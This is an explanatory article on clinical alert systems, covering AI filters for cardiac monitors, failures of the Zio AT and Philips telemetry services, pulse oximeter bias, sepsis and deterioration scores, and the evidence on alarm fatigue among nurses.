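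Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* that, in validation tests, Medtronic's filter removed 88.2% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and kept 99.2% of the true ones. For pauses, it removed 97.4% of the false alerts and kept all the true ones.

The improvement in ordinary clinics was smaller. Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 patients whose recorders used the filter with 13,211 whose recorders did not. A clinic with 600 patients would receive about 2,110 nonactionable alerts a year with the filter and 5,078 without it, a reduction of 58.5%. At 11.3 minutes per alert, that would save 559 hours of staff time a year.

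"Nonactionable" here includes true alerts about arrhythmias that the clinic already knew about, which the filter isn't meant to remove. This probably explains part of the gap between the clinic results and the validation tests. The comparison was not randomised, and the filter ran only on Medtronic's LINQ II model, so differences in hardware or patients could account for some of the reduction. The reduction was 50.1% compared with Medtronic's other models. Medtronic paid the article's open-access fee and employed two of its authors.

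*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 445 people in Scotland before and after their hospitals switched on the Medtronic filter, which avoided comparing different patients. The alerts that clinicians had to review fell by 1,752, from 4,261 to 2,509. But the filter hid only 1,007 alerts, so the other 745 of that drop had some other cause.

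A shorter second period may be part of the explanation. The paper describes the 12 months before and the 12 months after the filter was switched on in May 2025, but it was published in April 2026, only 11 months later. A more reliable figure is the share of alerts the filter hid in the second period, which was 29% (1,007 of the 3,516 that clinicians would otherwise have seen). The researchers did not assess what happened to patients, so the study can't show whether hiding these alerts was safe.

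Just 7% of the Scottish patients generated more than 90% of the alerts. Alexander and colleagues suggest checking these patients' signals and settings individually, which might reduce the workload further.

Filters from other companies have a similar trade-off. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* summarises several studies in which filters removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true atrial arrhythmias. At these rates, the filters would discard between 6 and 44 of every 1,000 true episodes.

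*Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* reports that a filter for the Assert-IQ recorder removed 183 of 252 false episodes and kept all 1,004 true ones. This raised the share of episodes that were true from 79.9% to 93.6%. When the share was calculated for each patient and then averaged, it rose only from 69.1% to 76.5%, evidently because many patients with few real episodes still had mostly false alerts. The filter's "100% sensitivity" applies only to true episodes that the recorder detected, because the filter cannot recover any that the recorder missed.

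### How a correct alert can go missing

A clinic cannot detect missing alerts by checking the ones it receives. If a recorder loses its connection, the clinic gets fewer alerts, and the service may even seem to have improved.

Gaps in remote monitoring are common. In the Scottish study, 104 of the 445 patients had a recorder that was disconnected from remote monitoring some of the time. In the study of 172 stroke patients, 30 either did not install the home equipment or did not transmit regularly.

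Recordings from mobile telemetry patches go through even more steps before they reach a doctor. The patient wears the patch on the chest for days or weeks while it records the ECG continuously. Its software selects possible arrhythmias, and the patient can press a button when they feel symptoms. The patch sends short recordings of both to a server, where a technician reviews them and contacts the doctor if the rhythm is serious enough. When the patient returns the patch, the company prepares a final report on the whole recording.

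A failure before the final report can delay treatment by days or weeks, even if a heart-monitoring patch detected the arrhythmia correctly. The FDA has documented two such failures, one in the patch's transmission and one on the server.

### The Zio AT transmission limit

In May 2023, the FDA sent iRhythm Technologies a warning letter about its Zio AT patch, after inspecting the company the previous summer. According to the letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), the patch could send no more than 100 recordings triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that it stopped transmitting but kept recording.

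The instructions did not tell doctors about the limit or what to do when a patch reached it. The report showed a small alert without an explanation. Patients received no information about the limit.

False detections could make a patch reach its limit of 500 automatic transmissions sooner. If frequent premature beats caused a patch to report atrial fibrillation 50 times a day, it would reach the limit in ten days. A dangerous arrhythmia on the eleventh day would not reach the technician until the patch was returned. The FDA says patches reached the limit more often than expected, but doesn't say how many of the transmissions were false.

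iRhythm had received complaints about the limit since at least 2019. It argued that the limit was part of the design and not a defect. The FDA disagreed, partly because iRhythm had advertised the patch for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring", when the agency had cleared it only for patients who did not need real-time monitoring.

A second fault was that when a patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm's system collected the ECG but nobody could read it. The company had known about this since at least 2017, and the inspectors confirmed 39 examples. Some of the inaccessible recordings showed arrhythmias that should have prompted a call to the doctor. In September 2022, iRhythm began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete.

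The complaints about the transmission limit included two deaths and significant arrhythmias that doctors were not told about in time. The FDA did not establish that the limit caused either death. Companies have 30 days to report any death to which their device may have contributed. iRhythm learned of two deaths among Zio AT users on 25 October 2021, but the FDA received those reports 11 and 13 months later. The company then reviewed 999,328 complaints and submitted 13 reports, but the FDA said the company had still left out two that it should have reported.

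### The Philips monitoring service

According to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, monitoring software from Philips and its subsidiary Braemar failed to send some ECG events to technicians between July 2022 and July 2024. The failure happened after the recordings had reached the server. The unsent events included atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia and severe heart block, and some met the criteria for notifying the doctor.

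A disabled step called "Secondary Analysis" caused the problem, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The recall record classifies this as a "use error", and Philips described it as a configuration problem. The record lists 41,282 customers and a quantity of about 130,000, but doesn't explain whether the second figure counts patients or periods of monitoring.

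Philips wrote to the customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended and nearly two and a half years after it began. It offered to reprocess the recordings, but doctors had to log in to a website and choose which patients to include. Any urgent arrhythmia found this way would appear in a new summary report, and Philips would not routinely phone the practice about it. Philips left it to doctors to tell their patients.

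The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and said it knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. These reports do not prove that the missing notifications caused the harm. To prove that for a particular patient, investigators would have to show that the patch had recorded the arrhythmia, that a technician would have notified the doctor, and that treatment could have started in time to help. Some harm may also have gone unreported, because a doctor who never received an alert had little reason to connect a patient's collapse with the monitoring service.

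## How do alerts built on other signals go wrong?

Hospital monitors also raise alarms for low blood oxygen and pauses in breathing. The sensors that measure oxygen and breathing sometimes give wrong readings, which can also raise or lower a predictive score, such as one for sepsis.

### How a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or earlobe and measures how much gets through. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it is carrying oxygen. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but normally only the blood in the arteries pulses with the heartbeat. The software therefore takes the part of each signal that pulses and divides it by the steady part. It then compares the two colours:

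R = (red pulse / steady red) / (infrared pulse / steady infrared)

To convert R into a percentage, manufacturers test volunteers who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers take samples of their arterial blood. A common textbook approximation is:

oxygen saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.5 gives a normal saturation of 97.5%. An R of 0.8 gives 90%, which was the default alarm limit at UCSF.

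When a patient moves, the blood in the veins also shifts, and the red and infrared signals vary by a similar amount. Adding the same amount to both pulses pulls R towards 1, which corresponds to a reading of 85%. The table shows this for a patient whose true saturation is 97.5%, with each pulse as a percentage of the steady light.

| Situation | Red pulse | Infrared pulse | R | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
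| Patient still, good circulation | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | 97.5% |
| Movement adds 1% to both | 1.5% | 2% | 0.75 | 91% |
| Movement adds 3% to both | 3.5% | 4% | 0.875 | 88% |
| Poor circulation, movement adds 0.3% to both | 0.35% | 0.4% | 0.875 | 88% |

In the last row, the patient has cold hands or low blood pressure, and the pulse is a tenth of its normal size, so a tenth of the movement causes the same false reading. Current oximeters filter out much of this disturbance, so their errors are usually smaller than in this simple model.

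Even a brief false low reading can set off an alarm. Drew and colleagues write that a monitor raises a limit alarm once a measurement has been outside its limits for a few seconds, which is one reason some hospitals have tried different oxygen limits and longer delays.

### Readings that are too high in people with darker skin

An oximeter reading that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low because it can keep the alarm silent. If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 88% and the oximeter reads 92%, a monitor with a lower limit of 90% raises no alarm, and a nurse who looks at the screen sees an acceptable number.

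This error is more common in people with dark skin. Dividing by the steady light should cancel the effect of light absorbed by skin pigment, but it does not always cancel all of it. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from patients at the University of Michigan. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

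The size of a pulse oximeter's error depends on the device. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, a laboratory comparison of 34 oximeters, found that 11 of them read higher relative to the true value in people with dark skin than in people with light skin.

The usual accuracy test can miss this kind of bias. It squares each error, averages the squares over all participants and takes the square root. US guidance from 2013 accepts a result of up to 3 percentage points. Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on 20 people with light skin and 4 with dark skin. If the readings are wrong by 2 points in the first group and 5 points too high in the second, the result is √((20 × 4 + 4 × 25) / 24), or about 2.7 points, and the oximeter passes.

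In the laboratory comparison, 22 of the 34 oximeters met the 2013 limit in groups of 24 participants. Only one met the stricter criteria that the researchers expected from the FDA, which also compare accuracy between skin tones. The other 33 are not necessarily biased, because more devices passed when the groups were larger, and 18 of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included.

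FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) sets out the new tests in draft form. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, manufacturers would test more people and classify their skin using both the Monk Skin Tone colour chart and an objective measurement. The FDA expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without major changes and intends to review new labels for those devices within 30 days.

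Progress has been slow. The first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old, according to researchers whose commentary is summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Van Alstin, in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, expected the final version of the FDA's guidance in 2025, but the agency's website still listed it as a draft in April 2026. The final version will not be binding and, as Healthcare Dive points out, will not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies.

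### False alarms for stopped breathing

Many monitors measure breathing through the ECG electrodes. The monitor passes a tiny, rapidly alternating current between two electrodes on the chest and measures the resistance. The resistance rises as the lungs fill with air and falls as they empty, and the software counts each rise as a breath. If it finds no breath for a set time, often about 20 seconds, it raises an apnea alarm, warning that breathing seems to have stopped.

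The change in resistance is small, often about one ohm out of several hundred. A patient who is asleep and breathing shallowly may produce a change too small for the software to count. The same can happen in a patient who breathes mainly with the belly, since the electrodes are on the chest. The monitor then reports apnea even though the patient is breathing.

Making the software more sensitive creates the opposite error. Each heartbeat also slightly changes the chest's resistance, so a sensitive detector can count heartbeats as breaths. If the patient then stops breathing, the monitor displays a respiratory rate of perhaps 70 and raises no apnea alarm. The manufacturer faces much the same choice as with small QRS complexes.

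The method measures chest movement rather than airflow. When the throat closes during sleep, the chest may keep straining against the blockage, and the monitor may count these efforts as breaths.

False apnea alarms are hard for staff to ignore. At UCSF, apnea alarms sounded two beeps by default, and the hospital had changed the alarm for an abnormal respiratory rate from the manufacturer's default, a silent message, to two beeps. If the breathing signal failed completely, perhaps because an electrode had come loose, the monitor sounded a continuous foghorn tone that the hospital could not reconfigure. The UCSF study does not report what share of breathing alarms were false.

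### How a wrong reading changes a combined score

Early warning scores combine several measurements because a patient's condition often worsens in several ways at once. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use, gives points for each abnormal vital sign, and a clinician should urgently review any patient whose total reaches five.

Suppose a patient has a pulse of 100 and a temperature of 38.5°C, which score one point each. Everything else is normal, except possibly the oxygen saturation. The table shows how an oximeter error changes the result.

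| True saturation | Oximeter reading | Points for oxygen | Total score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 0 | 2 | No urgent review |
| 97% | 90%, because of movement | 3 | 5 | Unnecessary urgent review |
| 91% | 91% | 3 | 5 | Urgent review |
| 91% | 94%, because the device reads high | 1 | 3 | Urgent review missed |

A clinician who sees only the total cannot tell that one bad reading supplied three of the five points.

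Automated scores can bring clinicians to a patient faster, even when the reading behind the score is wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* describes a nurse in Pennsylvania who noticed that a patient's heart rate was high. A drop in the patient's oxygen reading had already set off an automatic alert, and a critical care doctor arrived before she could open the chart. The high heart rate suggests that the patient may have needed help. But if a cold finger had caused the drop, the same alert could have taken the doctor away from someone else.

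That hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, made by Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. The Hospitalist describes the index as an ordinal logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability for each of several outcomes ranked by severity. The index's 31 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age.

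Epic's software recalculates the index every 15 minutes, but not every input is new each time. If nurses on a ward record vital signs every four hours, one wrong entry can affect 16 scores in a row. Nurses often check a monitor's reading before entering it in the record, which should catch some of these errors.

### How a score can be wrong when its inputs are right

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. But its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur after surgery and in many milder illnesses. A model that scores sepsis risk can therefore give a high score to a patient without sepsis, even when the measurements are accurate.

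Epic sold a sepsis score that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before independent researchers had tested it widely. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were:

- 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis
- the software raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%)
- 843 of those alerts (12%) were for patients with sepsis
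- the software missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%)

A patient with an alert was therefore less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model got 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

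Even some of the correct alerts came too late to help. Doctors had often already recognised the sepsis and started treatment. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. A model's accuracy can overstate its usefulness if its inputs include signs that a doctor already suspects the illness, such as an order for antibiotics.

NEJM Journal Watch cites the Michigan study as part of the mixed record of warning systems based on vital signs and similar measurements. In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. The Michigan figures do not apply to that version, and its accuracy is likely to vary between hospitals.

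### The Epic Deterioration Index in practice

The deterioration index also did poorly in a comparison with other scores. *Epic deterioration index falls short*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a study of six scores in 362,926 patient encounters at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.808, one of the lowest. The National Early Warning Score, which is simple enough to add up by hand, had an AUROC of 0.831.

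An alert can still help patients if it brings the right person to the bedside. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied software at 11 New Jersey hospitals that automatically notified the rapid response team when a patient's index reached 60. The team consists of critical care staff who treat patients elsewhere in the hospital.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Their in-hospital mortality was 23.1% before the change and 18.6% after it. Adjusted for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower after the change (odds ratio 0.82).

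The unadjusted percentages correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, so differences between the patients in the two periods explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Applying the adjusted odds ratio to the original death rate of 23.1% gives a new rate of 19.8%, or about one death fewer for every 30 high-risk patients. That would still be a large benefit if the alerts caused it.

It is hard to attribute the whole drop in deaths to extra visits by the response teams. The teams attended 25.3% of high-risk stays before the change and 37.5% after it, an increase of about 12 per 100 stays. To prevent 3.3 deaths per 100 stays on their own, these extra visits would have to save more than a quarter of the additional patients. Some of the benefit could have come from faster visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway. According to Rutgers Health, the researchers credit a combination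 of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the records and the automatic notifications.

Comparing two periods also cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals. In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn that events happening at the same time can strongly distort such comparisons. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the New Jersey hospital group was completing its move to Epic's record system while it developed the alerts.

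The makeup of the high-risk group could also have changed. If the new programme led nurses to record vital signs more often, more patients with mild illness might briefly have reached a score of 60. The group's death rate would then fall even if the programme saved no lives, unless the risk adjustment fully accounted for the change.

Patients who scored just below 60 are a useful comparison group, because they experienced the hospitals' other changes but did not set off an automatic notification. If deaths fell only among patients above the threshold, a general improvement in care would be a less likely explanation. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement does not include the death rate for patients just below the threshold.

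Rules that limit repeated alerts may also suppress necessary ones. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the software withholds a notification if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. This spares the team duplicate calls, but a false sepsis alert could also block a correct deterioration alert a few hours later.

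In an earlier study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, deaths among patients whose condition set off a notification fell from 22.0% to 17.3%, almost the same drop as in New Jersey. But the study included only 669 such patients, too few to rule out chance as the explanation (p = 0.122). Doctors prescribed antibiotics after 60.5% of notifications, compared with 47.4% without the system, so the system may have changed treatment.

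### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A Stanford study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), used a design that handles changes over time better. It covered 9,938 patients in 2021 and 2022. Nurses and doctors received an alert when a patient's Epic index reached 65. Patients who score 64 and 65 are probably about equally ill, but only a score of 65 sets off an alert. If their outcomes differ sharply, the alert and the response to it are the most likely cause.

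The alerts were associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower risk of at least one of three events: a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This result applies only to patients near the threshold, so it does not show how much the alerts help the sickest patients.

The result is also hard to compare with the one from New Jersey because Stanford treated a drop in rapid response calls as success, while the New Jersey programme was meant to work partly by prompting more of them. After an alert, a nurse and a doctor may discuss the patient and decide they don't need the response team, which would improve Stanford's count even if the patient's condition did not improve.

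A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in South Korean hospitals that will randomise the order in which groups of wards start using a score that predicts cardiac arrest. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company in Seoul.

### A randomised trial of nurses' concern

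Researchers have already completed a large randomised trial of CONCERN, a different kind of score, which is based on signs that nurses are worried about a patient. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the software analyses when and how often nurses assess each patient and updates a risk score every hour. Doctors and nurses see the score as green, yellow or red.

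An experienced nurse may notice a change in a patient before the vital signs become clearly abnormal. The nurse then checks the patient more often and writes more comments, but other staff rarely read them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. A red score may still be useful when the nurse learns nothing new from it, because it alerts the doctor to the change.

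The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use the score or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. These rates are far lower than those in New Jersey because the trial counted all patients, not just those at high risk.

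Liu, who summarised the trial for doctors, reports that after adjustment the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Liu also reports that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, although the adjusted ratio of 0.91 in the same summary implies about 9%.

This is better evidence of a benefit than the New Jersey study, because the units with and without the score operated at the same time and were assigned at random. But randomising 74 units balances the two groups less reliably than randomising 60,893 patients would. Staff also knew whether they had the score, so greater attention to patients at risk may have contributed to the result. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a score based on vital signs, so it does not show which kind of score works better.

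CONCERN can also be wrong even when every entry in the record is correct. A nurse with too many patients may check less often on someone who is getting worse, and the software could count the missing checks as a sign that the nurse isn't worried. If a hospital started requiring hourly checks for everyone on a ward, frequent checks would no longer show which patients worried the nurses, and the hospital would need to test the score again.

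## Do frequent false alarms make staff respond less?

In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after nurses failed to respond to a low heart rate alarm. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to his death, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010). The case made alarm fatigue widely known, although several other things had gone wrong. Laboratory experiments show that people respond less to unreliable alarms, but the evidence from hospitals is weaker.

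### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital

*Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012), written by three of the hospital's own staff, gives the most detailed account. The patient developed complete heart block during abdominal surgery, and doctors inserted a temporary pacing wire, which they removed soon afterwards. After more than a day in cardiac intensive care, he moved to a surgical ward, where he stayed on a monitor while waiting for a permanent pacemaker. On the fourth day after surgery he was well enough to walk in the hall with a nurse's help, and he saw his family less than an hour before he collapsed.

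The central monitor logged two alarms before and during the collapse. The first was for low blood oxygen. The second, for bradycardia (a slow heart rate), sounded for a long time. Both used the same two-beep signal, so nurses could not tell from the sound that the problem had changed.

Kowalczyk (2011) reports in the Boston Globe that the man's heart rate fell for about 20 minutes before his heart stopped. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs. At about 10:15 a nurse on a routine check found him without a pulse, and the resuscitation team could not revive him.

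A louder alarm of three high-pitched beeps should have sounded when his heart stopped. But someone had switched off the alarms for lethal arrhythmias at the central station, and the volume on the bedside monitor was off too. The hospital never found out who had switched off the arrhythmia alarms, or when. Staff did not know they could be switched off and had not noticed the on-screen message about it.

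*Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* (Kowalczyk, 2010) reports that hospital managers did not think anyone had turned off the heart alarm out of annoyance. The chief nurse suggested that someone might have meant only to pause it during an earlier emergency.

The hospital listed seven causes, including alarm fatigue. Nurses on the ward told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them. But the hospital also found that staff could not always hear alarms on a busy unit. Nurses would fail to remember the alarms whether they had tuned them out or never heard them, so their accounts don't show which happened.

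A case on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, has a clearer link to false alarms. A man with a heart attack and kidney failure was on a monitor that repeatedly reported asystole when his heart was beating. Staff silenced the alarms, and about four hours later they found him dead. According to the commentary, a working alarm would probably have sounded for the arrhythmia that killed him.

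### Why false alarms might slow a response

People may learn how often an alarm is true and respond about that often, which psychologists call probability matching. About 11% of the judged UCSF alarms were true, so a nurse who matched that rate would respond to about one alarm in nine. If the nurse chose those alarms at random, they would miss about eight out of nine real events.

Nurses do have other information, such as the type of alarm and the patient's recent condition. Probability matching therefore predicts that they will respond faster to types of alarm that are usually true, and to patients who have recently had a real problem. It also predicts that doubling the number of alarms will not change how nurses respond if the share of true ones stays the same.

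Habituation, by contrast, makes a repeated sound less noticeable, so the nurse fails to register the alarm rather than deciding to ignore it. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (2025) compared this to tolerance, with a threshold for alarms that rises over time. If habituation is the main problem, many true alarms should also dull the response, and an unfamiliar sound should restore it.

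Alarms also compete with other work. Kowalczyk reports that a 15-bed unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital recorded an average of 942 alarms a day. If each took a minute to handle, they would take up nearly 16 hours of nursing time a day. A nurse who is giving another patient medication may silence an alarm or respond late, even while believing it could be real. If so, responses should be slower whenever nurses are busy and faster when a hospital adds staff.

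Shared responsibility can cause delays too. A director at ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical technology, told Kowalczyk that on units where every nurse is responsible for every alarm, each may assume someone else will respond. If so, reducing false alarms might help less than assigning each alarm to a particular nurse.

### Laboratory experiments

The strongest evidence that false alarms make people respond less comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the share of alarms that were true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a series in which 138 students worked on other tasks while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. The urgency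 of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task had modest effects on the response rate.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several other experiments in which false alarms reduced trust, slowed reactions and made people less likely to respond. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect. The effect was much weaker in experiments where people could check whether an alarm was valid, though this also depended on how busy they were.

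Nurses can often make such a check by looking at the patient or the tracing. They also know their patients and are responsible for their safety, while students in a laboratory harm nobody by ignoring an alarm. The experiments show that unreliable alarms can reduce responses, but they don't show how large the effect is on a ward.

### Video studies of nurses

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and timed how long a nurse took to enter, or to look in through a door or window, after an alarm. They included only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room and that were of a type that could signal an emergency.

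The researchers then counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the time in minutes by which nurses had responded to 50% and 90% of the alarms.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | 0–29 | 30–79 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, half answered | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Intensive care, 90% answered | 18.6 | 22.5 | 32.0 |
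| General ward, half answered | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| General ward, 90% answered | 25.0 | 44.6 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the general ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

The figures for 80 or more alarms are the least certain because they come from only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. Bonafide and colleagues chose 80 as the cutoff because only about 5% of patients had that many alarms. They filmed just 40 patients, so one or two unusual patients could account for much of the last column.

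The study was also too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse with a very sick second patient might respond slowly for reasons unrelated to earlier alarms. Filming may have changed behaviour too, since four nurses said that knowing about the cameras made them respond faster.

The study also does not isolate the effect of false alarms. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about a patient's condition described it correctly, but only 12.9% were actionable. Many of the alarms that preceded a slow response were therefore correct but not actionable. If nurses were learning from experience, they may have learned that alarms rarely required action, rather than that the monitor was often wrong.

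### What changed in the larger study

Bonafide's team then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a medical unit in 2014 and 2015, this time adjusting for other factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that several factors affected response time, but the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not.

| Faster responses | Median, minutes | Slower responses | Median, minutes |
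|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal arrhythmia | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | Earlier alarms had not | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

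Nurses responded more slowly when they had more patients, which supports the explanation that competing tasks delay responses. Workload or differences between patients could explain much of the link between alarms and slow responses in the earlier study. But nurses also responded faster to lethal arrhythmia alarms and to patients whose earlier alarms had needed intervention, which suggests that they also judge how likely an alarm is to matter.

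This result does not rule out alarm fatigue over a longer period. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. Nurses who had worked with such alarms for years may already have lost confidence in them, in which case another two hours would make little difference. That could explain why nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, though experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait.

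The Swedish study *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments and found that alarm load had only a small effect on how staff responded to urgent alarms. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds.

The median response time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was severe, and for every 4.8 when it was not. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship held at higher rates, doubling that number would add about one second to the response to a severe alarm and 25 seconds for a minor one. These results are consistent with staff putting urgent alarms first when there are too many to answer. They are weaker evidence about patient safety, because staff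 can confirm an alarm without examining the patient.

### What incident reports can show

In April 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about alarm fatigue. The alert cited 98 alarm-related events reported by hospitals and other providers for January 2009 to June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function (ECRI, 2013). Bonafide and colleagues note that the Joint Commission named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor.

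The alert also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in an FDA database between January 2005 and June 2010, according to *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* in Becker's ASC Review. The Boston Globe counted 216 in the same database over the same period, based on a search that ECRI ran for its reporter, Kowalczyk, using the words "death", "alarm" and "monitor". The Joint Commission's alert also covered ventilators and other devices, which probably explains much of the difference.

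Kowalczyk read the 216 reports and sorted them by cause:

- In 49 cases the hospital said there had been no warning, but the monitor's records showed that the alarm had worked. The volume was often too low.
- In 25 cases staff had silenced the alarm, deliberately or by accident.
- In 40 cases the alarm had not sounded, usually because staff had not set it up properly or turned it on.
- In nearly 100 cases the manufacturer could not determine what had happened.

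Some reports describe very long delays. Philips reported that one of its monitors at a hospital sounded at least 19 alarms for dangerous arrhythmias over nearly two hours. Staff temporarily silenced them at the central station without treating the patient, who died. Alarm fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the report does not give the staff's reasons.

Alarm-related deaths can also have causes other than fatigue. The Maryland Department of Health describes a patient who went into cardiac arrest in intensive care while his nurse was away. The alarm was too quiet to hear outside his room, and no one was assigned to watch the central monitor. In an analysis of 35 monitor-related deaths in Pennsylvania, ECRI attributed 28 to staff failures but only nine to alarm fatigue.

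These classifications depend on who investigates. Manufacturers write the FDA reports and usually conclude that their device worked and staff were at fault. Kowalczyk, in her advice to other reporters, suggests that when an alarm sounds and nobody responds, the hospital probably has a problem with desensitised nurses. That may often be true, but using it as a rule would misclassify alarms missed because of low volume, short staffing or poor ward layout as alarm fatigue.

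Incident reports also do not record how many alarms sounded or how often staff arrived in time, so nobody can use them to calculate the risk of missing a real emergency. Underreporting means the true number of deaths may be much higher, but even a complete count would not show whether fewer false alarms would have prevented those deaths.

### Questionnaires and direct observation

Much recent research is based on nurses' reports of their experience. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep disturbances related to alarms. This is a good reason to reduce the noise, but it doesn't show whether nurses respond less. Nurses who find alarms exhausting may still respond to every one, and those who report little annoyance may miss an emergency because they hardly notice the alarms.

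*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care*, a 2026 survey, measured both alarm fatigue and missed care at a single point in time. Surveys like this could find a link between the two even if alarms caused none of the missed care, because understaffing can make nurses feel worn down by alarms and also leave them too little time to finish their work.

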